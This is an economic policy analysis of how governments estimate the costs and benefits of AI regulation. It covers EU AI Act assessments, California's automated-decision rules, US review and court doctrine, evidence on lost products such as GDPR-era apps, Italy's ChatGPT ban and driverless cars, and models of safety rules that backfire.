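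The European Commission put a monetary value on few of the AI Act's benefits. The *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), from the body that checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, reproduces a table that lists "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable", which a note defines as impossible to calculate. The table lists trust and wider use of AI as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that someone with much more data could estimate them. The Board rejected the first draft of the assessment and asked for clearer costs, a fuller set of options and indicators of success, but not for an estimate of the harm the Act would prevent. It approved the second draft but complained that the Commission had still not justified its cost figures.

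In the same table, the row for indirect compliance costs is blank, although the full assessment discussed some of these costs in words. Staff expected that developers might shift investment towards uses of AI that the Act did not cover. They also accepted that some products might never reach the European market, such as recruitment software that was profitable only if its maker did not have to stop it discriminating against women. Losing that product would matter to few people, but a real benefit is lost when a small firm abandons a harmless product because of the fixed cost of documentation. Staff did not try to estimate how many harmless products would be abandoned. Independent researchers have since tried to measure this kind of lost innovation.

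The Act that took effect in August 2024 included duties that the Commission's 2021 assessment had not covered. Legislators had added rules for general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots, and a requirement that firms make sure staff who work with AI understand it.

### Liability rules for AI in 2022

The Commission next proposed to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. It described the main benefit, compensation for victims, only in words, but it estimated a side benefit, growth in the European AI market, in euros. Legal certainty and customers' trust would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to that market, according to the draft figures in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022). Staff got this range by assuming that the rules would increase sales by 5 percent in the part of the market where unclear liability held firms back. They had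 no figure for the compensation victims were missing, because most of the products were not yet on sale and nobody had data on the damage.

On the cost side, staff expected insurance premiums to rise by €5 million to €16 million a year. Much of that increase is a transfer, since insurers would pay for damage that victims would otherwise have borne themselves. Commission researchers also modelled one product, the robot vacuum cleaner, in detail and found a welfare gain of €30 million to €54 million.

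The Board doubted the estimates because the supporting study had not modelled the options the Commission was comparing, and businesses did not seem to expect the gains that staff had predicted for them. The Board also asked for a baseline that included the AI Act, which should reduce accidents and so the need for compensation. Otherwise, the same improvement could be counted as a benefit of both laws. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after concluding that legislators were unlikely to agree on it.

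### Britain's evidence paper in 2023

The British government commissioned a broader model from Frontier Economics. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compared two hypothetical schemes, a central AI regulator and changes to the rules of existing regulators, with a baseline of no new AI regulation. The model included sales lost when a regulator bans a product, firms' reactions to compliance costs, the effects of regulation on investment and customers' trust, the government's own spending, and costs to ordinary firms that build AI for their own use. In an annex, Frontier criticised the EU's supporting study for calculating only compliance costs.

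In Frontier Economics' modelling, bans reduced the value of the AI market far more than any other measure did. Greater trust could offset a significant part of the cost of regulation, although the firm called this finding indicative because it had little information on trust. It also thought the model could understate the damage, because the model left out research spending and lost productivity in industries that buy AI.

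The consultants could not put a value on the harm that regulation prevents, so they discussed it in words and warned readers to consider the words and numbers together. The warning was necessary because the more effective a scheme was at removing dangerous products, the worse it would look in the model. For example, if a hypothetical product earned £10 million a year and did £50 million of damage, the model would show a ban as a £10 million loss and leave out the £50 million of damage.

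Sales are also an imperfect measure of what people lose. The loss to society is much smaller than the lost sales if buyers of a banned product find a substitute that is nearly as good, and larger if they valued the product at far more than its price. Frontier Economics measured the effect on the AI market, which is narrower than the effect on the public. The government's white paper of the same month adopted neither scheme and instead asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles without new legislation.

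### California's rules on automated decisions

California requires a full economic assessment when an agency expects a rule to have an impact of more than $50 million in a year. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency assessed a package of rules that required firms to audit their cybersecurity and assess privacy risks. The package also gave people rights over automated decisions about them, including a right to opt out of some. The agency estimated that the package would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year.

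The agency also estimated that the package would reduce losses from cybercrime by about $1.5 billion in the first year and by $66 billion in 2036. That gain comes from better security and has little to do with automated decisions. The agency described the benefits of the automated-decision rules, such as privacy and fairer treatment, without putting a dollar value on them.

Business groups and some state politicians objected to the cost, and in 2025 the agency narrowed the rules. It stopped treating targeted advertising as an automated decision, for example, and limited the rules to technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgement. Its estimate of the first-year cost fell to about $1.2 billion, and the part due to automated decisions fell from about $834 million to $143 million.

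The cost fell by 83 percent mainly because the agency narrowed the rule, not because it found that the original duties were cheap. The narrower rule also gave people less protection, but that protection had never been given a monetary value, so the revision appeared in the figures as a saving with no loss. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and firms have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

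### The 2025 amendment to the AI Act

In November 2025, before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, the Commission proposed amending the Act to delay those duties until standards or other support were ready, and to ease several other requirements. Firms comply with the duties largely by following harmonised standards, which are agreed technical specifications, and the standards were late. Some countries had also not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the Act.

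The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates yearly savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million from five changes.

| Change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| End firms' duty to train staff in AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay high-risk duties until standards exist | 34 percent × €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
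| Move some supervision from national authorities to the Commission | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Extend simpler paperwork to mid-sized firms | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| End registration of systems exempt from high-risk status | 1,485 firms × €100 | About €0.15 million |

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) announced savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from a package that changed rules on data, cookies and cybersecurity as well as AI.

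The training duty accounts for between half and three quarters of the AI savings. Legislators added it to the Act after the 2021 assessment, which therefore did not estimate its cost or benefit. The figure of €1,000 per firm is little more than a guess. In a survey of companies that had volunteered to apply the Act early, 36 percent expected to spend up to €10,000 a year. Staff judged that the true average was much lower, because the survey included too many large firms and many companies would train their workers anyway. The €1,000 therefore covers only what firms would spend because of the duty. Some of that money would presumably have bought extra training, but staff subtracted nothing from the savings for any benefit lost by ending the duty.

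The 34 percent for the delay comes from the same survey, which asked how much more compliance would cost without standards. A fifth of firms expected an increase of over 80 percent, 13 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent gave no figure. Taking 80 percent for the top group and the midpoints for the others gives:

0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 = 34

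This treats every firm that gave no answer as expecting no increase. Averaging only the firms that answered gives an expected increase of about 57 percent, and the saving becomes €113 million to €340 million. The Commission may therefore have understated the benefit of delay to business.

The European Commission did not estimate how much protection people would lose if duties under the AI Act were delayed. Its discussion of the question took up little more than a page and gave neither the number of people affected nor a value for the harm. Staff wrote that the delay could "slightly delay" the Act's social benefits and postpone its protection of fundamental rights. They weighed this against the risk that, without standards, the duties would be unworkable or extremely costly, which would restrict the freedom to run a business. They concluded that the delay "appears proportionate".

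The reasoning is also inconsistent. Staff said the amendment would not change the Act's effect on safety, because it left the requirements alone. But a safety requirement that starts a year late gives no protection during that year. In the proposal, published the same day, the European Commission used the same argument to say it expected no change in the effect on fundamental rights either, although its staff had acknowledged a delay.

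The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment. It called the changes technical and said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Yet legislators soon chose between two ways of timing the duties. The Commission wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council and the Parliament rejected this and set fixed dates. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. If the standards are still missing on those dates, firms will face the extra cost that the Commission counted as a saving.

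The Commission had a reasonable case for delay because, without standards or authorities, many firms would not have known how to comply and nobody would have checked them. The lost protection might therefore have been small, but staff could still have estimated it by asking how many firms would have complied on time and how many people their systems affect.

Critics made a similar point about the savings. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warned that other effects could outweigh the savings. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that a lender using a biased model could refuse someone a loan, or an insurer could charge them more based on their predicted health, without their knowledge. The Act might prevent such harms, but Norwood did not estimate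 how common they are.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### AI rules that nobody has to assess

Legislators can add a rule to a bill without estimating its effects. The final amendment, which members of the European Parliament approved in June, bans apps that make fake nude images of real people (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Commission's staff had not assessed such a ban because the Commission's proposal did not contain one. The ban probably passes any sensible cost-benefit test, because the harm is plain and few people would miss the product. The lack of an assessment matters more for the duties on general-purpose models, whose costs and benefits could both be large.

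American states have passed several AI laws without a full cost-benefit analysis. When California's legislature considered its 2025 law on the largest AI developers, committee staff looked at the cost to the state budget, which leaves out what developers spend and what the public gains. California required a detailed assessment of its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, but not of this law, which addresses catastrophic risks from AI. Agencies don't have to estimate the effects of settlements either, such as when a state sues an AI company and the company agrees to check its users' ages.

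Voluntary commitments also fall outside the system, because President Clinton's 1993 order covers statements that an agency intends to have "the force and effect of law". On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This agreement resembles the imagined rule on outside testing and could have many of the same side effects, such as leaks of private data and delayed releases, but no one was required to list them.

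The accord will still affect later assessments because it changes the baseline. Measured against that baseline, a rule that made outside audits compulsory in 2027 would appear to have low costs and almost no benefit, although much of its value might lie in stopping companies from abandoning their promises.

### How far analysis can stop an American rule

An American agency cannot normally publish a significant rule until OIRA has finished reviewing it. OIRA can return a rule because the analysis is poor, but it seldom does. Susan Dudley, who ran the office from 2007 to 2009, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 percent of the rules they submitted and that OIRA returned less than 1 percent. Staff settle most disagreements by negotiation. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock concluded in 2008 that economic analysis had had little effect on regulation. Agencies often write the analysis after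 they have chosen the rule. An administration that badly wants an AI rule can usually get it past its own reviewers. Since 2025, though, review has also covered independent agencies, and a rule with a strong analysis can still stall if the agency cannot find ten others to repeal.

Courts can also reject a rule. The 1993 order gives nobody a right to sue, so a company cannot challenge a rule merely because the agency ignored OMB's guidance. It can sue if a statute required the agency to consider cost, or if the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", the standard in the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges then ask whether the agency considered the important issues and explained its choice, not whether its estimate was the best one. Courts reject roughly three in ten challenged rules, usually for reasons unrelated to the economics.

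Courts have decided several leading cases on indirect effects, and they often let an agency redo an analysis that left one out. In 1981 the federal road-safety agency repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, arguing that drivers would simply detach the belts. The Supreme Court overturned the repeal in 1983, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone and had too little evidence about what drivers would do. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of a ban on asbestos, partly because the EPA had not weighed the dangers of substitutes, including brakes that might work less well. In 1992 another court sent back a fuel-economy standard because the road-safety agency had avoided saying whether smaller cars would lead to more deaths. The agency explained why it expected no significant effect on safety, and the court upheld the standard in 1995.

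Agencies have more freedom with benefits they cannot measure. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule on shareholder voting because the Securities and Exchange Commission had assessed its economic effects poorly. In 2013 the same court upheld a rule that made certain investment funds register and report data, although the regulator had not put a dollar value on avoiding a financial crisis. The judges wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". An agency defending a rule meant to prevent rare AI disasters would probably cite that sentence.

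The Supreme Court has since changed how agency rules can be challenged in court. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. If an agency used an old law on product safety or trade to require tests of AI models, its reading of the law would be more open to challenge than its economic analysis. The Court said that judges should still defer to agencies on facts and policy, but in *Ohio v. EPA*, also in 2024, it blocked a pollution plan because the agency had probably not answered an important objection. A third ruling that year, *Corner Post*, allows a company to challenge a rule within six years of first being harmed by it, so a new AI firm can sue over a rule issued before the firm existed.

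In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more room to limit the effects they study. In *Seven County*, a case about a planned oil railway in Utah, it held that the agency did not have to study pollution from the extra drilling and refining the line might encourage. The ruling concerned environmental reviews, which are a separate legal duty from cost-benefit analysis, but an agency writing an AI rule could still cite it when declining to trace remote consequences, such as what other countries' developers might do years later. The ruling would help the agency much less if a company had sent it evidence of a specific danger the rule would create and the agency had not responded.

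## How much benefit does an AI safety rule delay or prevent?

The European Commission never estimated what people would lose if the AI Act kept harmless products off the market. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of loss for a few digital technologies, and opponents of AI regulation rely heavily on some of the results.

### Why lost products are easy to overlook

Suppose an AI tutoring program would earn its maker $5 million and would be worth $50 million to its pupils beyond what they pay. If a rule costs $4 million to obey, the maker complies, and an analyst who adds up firms' compliance spending records a cost of $4 million. If the rule costs $6 million, the maker drops the program and spends nothing on compliance, so the analyst records a cost of zero, although society has lost $55 million.

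Firms rarely spend more on compliance than they expect to earn from a product, because they can withdraw it instead. Users' gains from the product can exceed those earnings, so when a rule removes or delays useful products, the forgone benefit is often its largest cost.

The benefit that a rule delays or prevents is also its least visible cost. Someone injured by a faulty product can complain, sue or talk to a journalist, but a pupil who would have learned faster with a program that doesn't exist cannot know it, so officials hear only from the injured.

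A rule can take benefits away in four ways, and each needs a different measurement.

| How people lose the benefit | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A developer holds back a finished model while outsiders test it | What the new model adds, for as long as people wait |
| Abandonment | A firm withdraws an existing product because changing it would cost too much | The product's value, minus the value of the next best one |
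| Less entry | A start-up never begins because legal advice would use up its funds | The average value of the missing products, including the rare big successes |
| Lower quality | A maker of medical software postpones an improvement that would need fresh approval | What the improvement is worth to patients |

Small firms are the most likely to stay out of the market, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for firms of any size. Documentation and legal advice costing €300,000 would take 30 percent of a firm's revenue if it sells €1 million a year, but 0.03 percent if it sells €1 billion.

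### The cost of a delay

The basic formula for a delay is:

cost = (yearly benefit of the product − yearly benefit of what people use instead) × years of delay

Suppose testing holds back a new AI model for one month. The model would be worth $40 billion a year to its users, who meanwhile use an older one worth $36 billion a year:

($40 billion − $36 billion) × 1/12 = $333 million

An analyst who didn't count the older model as a substitute would get $3.3 billion, ten times too much. The value of the substitute also depends on which developers the rule covers. If it holds back only one, customers can switch to a rival's newest model, but if it holds back all of them, customers have only older models and lose more.

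Most products gain users gradually, which makes it harder to choose the yearly benefit. Imagine a product with no substitute that would bring $20 million of benefits in its first year and $45 million more each year until it reached $200 million in the fifth. A one-year delay seems to cost only the first $20 million. But if every later stage also arrives a year late, people lose $20 million in the first year and $45 million in each of the next four:

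$20 million + 4 × $45 million = $200 million

Before discounting, the delay reduces the total benefit by a full year of the mature benefit, and most of the loss comes after the product has gone on sale. If people who had to wait adopt the product faster and catch up, the loss could be close to $20 million.

A rule that makes every new model a month late leaves users permanently a month behind. If the yearly benefits of AI would otherwise grow by $60 billion each year, this lag costs about $5 billion a year. That assumes developers keep working on the next model while testers examine the current one. If developers have to stop, the lag and its yearly cost grow with each generation of models.

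### Apps lost after Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It restricts what firms can do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps leaving the store rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter when the law took effect, and within months about a third of all apps had gone. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

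ITIF (2022) publicised the finding that more than a third of apps had to leave, but those apps accounted for only 3.3 percent of usage, so most people would barely have noticed.

The fall in new apps probably matters more. Usage of the apps launched after the law, relative to the number of Android users, was 45.3 percent lower than usage of earlier launches. The number of launches fell by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the missing apps would have been about as popular as the ones that appeared. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, higher costs would have deterred only the likely failures, and usage would have fallen little. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to release an app they had already built.

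Janßen and colleagues then estimated how much users would eventually lose, once newer and smaller generations of apps had replaced all the older ones. If the missing apps were a random selection, users would lose 32 percent of the value they got from apps. But launches of very popular apps fell somewhat less than launches overall, which suggests that developers can predict success to a small extent. Accounting for this reduced the estimated loss to 17.5 percent. In a separate test, they assumed that users could replace one app with another much more easily and estimated a loss of about 13 percent.

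All three estimates assume that the law caused the whole fall in new apps. The law protects Europeans wherever the developer is based, so the researchers could not find an unaffected group of apps to use as a comparison. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did between 37.7 and 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), two Oxford computer scientists, argued in *Response* that most of the departures came from Google clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store at about the same time. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, well before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop.

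This objection is strong for the figures on departing apps but weaker for those on new apps. Launches on Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. The law may not fully explain the fall either, because the market may have matured. Launches on Google's store kept falling, from about 200,000 a quarter before the law to about 100,000 soon after it and 60,000 in 2020. The estimates of 13 to 32 percent are therefore better read as the loss if the law caused the whole decline than as a measurement of its effect.

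### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned at the end of the month. ChatGPT stayed available in other European countries, which gave researchers the comparison group that the app study lacked. They studied software developers, whose daily work is visible on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

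Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, released within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, compared more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. That figure came from one measure, the chance that a developer who belonged to a company or other organisation would publish a finished version of some software, which only 2.4 percent of these developers did on a typical day. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

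A larger study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), did not confirm the finding. It used more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of code. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. They cited an experiment in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39 percent of the time.

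*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same ban, found that it cut Italian developers' productivity by 8.7 percent. The three estimates range from a large but brief drop to no overall effect, depending on which developers were studied and how their work was measured.

Substitutes probably kept the loss small. GitHub's AI coding assistant still worked during the ban, and Italians searched much more often for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and so can get around a national block. These workarounds reduce the loss from the ban, but they also reduce whatever privacy it protected.

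The estimates from Italy's ChatGPT ban are a poor guide to what a ban would cost in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and few people's jobs depended on it. AI now does far more of the work in programming, so losing access would cost more per day. The more useful lesson is that a ban on one product costs little when people can easily switch to another, whereas a ban on all such products could cost a great deal.

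### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the clearest case of a delay that could cost lives, because the product replaces something dangerous. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, modelled how many Americans would die on the roads if carmakers sold such cars early or waited until they were nearly perfect. They tested 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

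| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10 percent better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90 percent safer | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Share of miles reaches 80 percent | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives over a 20-year delay, or about 26,000 lives per year of delay. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them.

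The model assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In these two futures, however, early release brings near-perfect cars only about five years sooner. Most of the extra lives are saved because drivers start replacing their old cars twenty years earlier.

Kalra warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry and cost more lives than a cautious start would. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company that develops driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

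No company sold the public a car in 2020 that could drive itself everywhere a little better than a human. The industry's leader, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, instead runs driverless taxis in a limited number of cities. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, it reports about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had on similar streets. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury.

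This is strong evidence of a benefit, although it comes from the company. Waymo bases the comparison on crashes it must report to federal regulators and publishes the list so others can check the result. It adjusts the human crash rate for the streets where its cars drive most, and for minor injuries that people never report to the police. Quartz (2026) noted that the research was peer-reviewed, but that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's record is therefore little evidence of how safe a car sold for use anywhere would be.

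These figures allow a rough estimate of what a halt would cost. Waymo avoided one serious crash for roughly every 5 million miles, and its cars covered up to 50 million miles between March and June 2026. A three-month suspension at that pace would mean about ten more serious crashes:

50 million miles ÷ 5 million miles per crash avoided = 10

The true number would probably be lower, because this estimate assumes that average human drivers would otherwise cover every mile. Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home instead, and a robotaxi also drives empty between passengers.

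Analysts also cannot assume that Waymo's competitors match its record. In 2018 General Motors (GM) asked federal regulators to exempt a driverless car from standards written for human drivers. The regulators took 15 months to ask for public comment, and GM withdrew the request in 2020 without a decision. An analyst who used Waymo's figures to estimate the benefit lost to this delay would probably overstate it. GM's driverless-taxi company, Cruise, lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

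### The case that the losses outweigh the rules

*Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025) makes the general argument against American state rules. Levine is a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, which promotes technology, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the paper. He argues that a rule uses government money and reduces output in the short run, and prevents inventions in the long run. AI has uses across the economy, so a rule on the underlying models could slow progress in medicine, teaching and manufacturing at once.

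Levine cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a 5 percent gain would be worth $6 trillion a year. A rule that delayed the whole gain by one month would cost $500 billion, far more than any government's estimate of the cost of complying with AI rules.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which usually argues for light regulation, told the White House science office in comments that regulators know little about a new technology, so an early rule is likely to forbid useful things and miss the real dangers. If they wait, they can write a better rule later, and economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value". ICLE argues that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products cover most of the harm AI does in the meantime.

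The $500 billion figure depends on whether the benefits of AI are limited by how soon new models arrive or by how quickly people put them to use. If hospitals and factories need years to reorganise their work around AI, getting the next model a month late may hardly slow them down. If most of the gain comes from using the newest model as soon as it appears, for example in scientific research, the delay costs close to the full amount. No one has measured this for an AI safety rule, and few rules would hold back every use of AI at once.

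Levine's main historical evidence is the gap between America and Europe. He notes that 36 of the world's 50 most valuable technology firms are American and three are European, and calls European regulation "a key culprit". But most of those American firms were already large before the GDPR took effect, and long before the AI Act. Europe also has less venture capital and many separate national markets, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap regulation caused.

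He also cites the app study as evidence that the GDPR burdened start-ups. That evidence applies better to some AI rules than to others. There are hundreds of thousands of app developers, often with little money, so a modest cost can deter many of them. The AI Act's high-risk duties could similarly deter a start-up that builds recruitment or medical software on someone else's model. But very few companies can train the most powerful models. By one count, only 12 developers have probably passed the computing threshold for the AI Act's strictest duties on models. A testing rule for those 12 would deter few start-ups directly, though it could delay the products that start-ups build on their models.

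ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 American law that stopped regulators from setting safety standards to protect passengers on commercial spacecraft until 2023, unless there was a serious accident. ICLE credits the law with helping to create the reusable rocket and private space station industry. But the restriction covered the safety of people on board, and reusable rockets mostly launch satellites. Regulators licensed those launches throughout. Space passengers must also accept the risks in writing, which people harmed by someone else's AI system have not done.

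ICLE's medical example is more convincing. American rules for medical devices assumed a fixed design, so software that improves with use could need a new review for each significant change. Patients would keep getting the older, less accurate version while they waited. The regulator has responded by letting manufacturers set out planned changes in advance, and finalised its guidance on this in December 2024. This keeps the review and much of the benefit, and a rule on testing AI models could work the same way.

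Option value can also favour delaying a model's release. A developer who holds a model back can still release it later, but cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. Delaying release therefore preserves a choice for everybody, whereas delaying regulation preserves one for the government. The value of keeping that choice depends on how serious and how permanent the possible harm is.

### When a lost product is not a loss

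Profit and the lost sales in Britain's evidence paper both leave out users' gains and harm to other people, so either measure can understate or overstate what society loses when a product disappears.

Suppose a voice-cloning app earns its maker $10 million and is worth another $15 million to its users, while the people they imitate or deceive suffer $40 million of harm. A rule that removes the app forgoes $25 million of benefit and prevents $40 million of harm, for a net gain to society of $15 million. A lobbyist who reports only the forgone benefit makes a good rule look bad, and an official who reports only the prevented harm overstates the gain.

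Part of the profit may also come from customers who would otherwise have bought a nearly identical product. Janßen and colleagues recognised that when every product has a fixed cost, a market can attract too many products, because each new one gains partly by taking users from others. They calculated that the store already had too many apps before the law if users' total gain was less than 28 percent of what the researchers had estimated. They could not rule this out because they had little confidence in their dollar estimate.

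They also compared the loss with the gain in privacy. Their main estimate was that each user would lose $28.74 a year. After the law, the average app asked for about 0.1 fewer permissions to see sensitive data, such as a user's contacts or location. Earlier studies had valued each permission at $0.25 to $2.50 a year, and people use about 45 apps, so at the top of that range the gain was:

45 × 0.1 × $2.50 = $11.25 a year

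The gain therefore covered at most two fifths of the loss. But the $28.74 figure is based on the 32 percent loss in value. If the loss was 13 percent, the same calculation gives about $11.70, almost equal to the highest estimate of the privacy gain. If developers also had some foresight, the loss would be smaller still. On these figures, the law could have been nearly neutral for app users or caused them a large net loss. The calculation leaves out the law's effects on privacy outside apps.

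Users' behaviour does not establish how much they value privacy. In the researchers' model, people seemed to prefer apps that asked for more sensitive data. That could mean they don't mind sharing it, that apps that collect more data offer more features, or that few people read the requests.

### One country's loss and the world's loss

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act's costs fall mainly on American firms, whose chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic. Fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide revenue, so a company could be fined far more than it earns from AI. Nagrath fears that American firms will have less to invest while Chinese firms, which sell little AI in Europe, catch up.

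The 7 percent ceiling on fines applies to banned uses such as social scoring, and the ceiling for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is 3 percent. A fine is a transfer, and a firm that obeys the law doesn't pay it. Nagrath doesn't estimate the products or investment lost because of the Act, so her evidence shows who bears the burden but not its size.

Her argument also concerns America's position, which can worsen without any loss to the world as a whole. The table separates the two.

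| Effect of a rule | Loss to one country | Loss to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Customers switch from an American model to an equally good Chinese one | American firms lose profits | None |
| A developer releases a model late in Europe only | Europeans go without it for a time | The same loss |
| Developers delay a model everywhere because of one country's rule | That country bears part of the loss | Everyone's loss, including people in countries without the rule |
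| Europe fines an American company | The company's shareholders lose, while European taxpayers gain | None, unless the company then invests less in useful products |

An American agency could reasonably care about the first row, especially if it thinks China's gain would make Americans less safe. But that danger is a separate countervailing risk and needs its own evidence. Counting an American firm's lost sales as a loss to humanity would be a mistake, because the customers still have a product.

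The third row describes the reverse mistake, in which a regulator counts only the effects on its own citizens and misses most of the cost. Janßen and colleagues checked apps that had disappeared from the German version of Google's store and found that they were also gone from versions for countries outside the EU. In 2018 Europe supplied less than 18 percent of the store's revenue. If the GDPR did remove useful apps, most of the people who lost them were probably not Europeans.

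## Can an AI safety rule make AI less safe?

A safety rule that delays or removes useful products can still protect people as intended. An offsetting effect cancels some of that protection, and a large one can leave people in more danger than if there were no rule. Researchers could look for offsetting effects of seat-belt laws in years of crash records, but most AI safety rules are too new for that. The evidence on AI consists of conjecture, models that work out what follows from a set of assumptions, and experiments that record how people behaved in a test.

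| Possible offset | How it would reduce safety | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The duty falls on the wrong firm | A developer does less because its customer must do more | Two models, which disagree |
| AI development or use moves abroad | People rely on models that the rule doesn't cover | Conjecture, with rough cost estimates |
| The delay fades | Developers keep improving AI by other means | Forecasting models |
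| Labels mislead | People trust whatever has no label | Experiments, mostly on fact-checkers' warnings |
| Human review fails | Reviewers accept the machine's mistakes, and organisations rely on the reviewers | Experiments for the first part, conjecture for the second |

### A weak duty on the wrong firm

Many AI products are built by two companies, a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to a use such as answering patients' questions. A regulator might prefer to put a safety duty on the specialist, because a medical chatbot can do harm that a grammar checker can't. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which that choice can make the final product less safe.

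Their model is a game with four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and decides how safe to make it.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can add more safety but can't remove any.

If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. Safety is a single number, and customers pay more for a safer product. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally, their profits are:

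developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the developer adds)²

specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 to safety, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety of 0.40 and puts the duty on the specialist alone. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the product already exceeded the requirement. The developer can add no safety, knowing that the specialist must still reach 0.40. It then collects half of 0.40, or 0.20, and spends nothing, which leaves it with slightly more than it earned before. The specialist pays 0.16 to earn 0.20, which is still better than walking away.

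The developer does nothing only because the rule protects it from the consequences. Without the rule, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, final safety would have been 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125.

The table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
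|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

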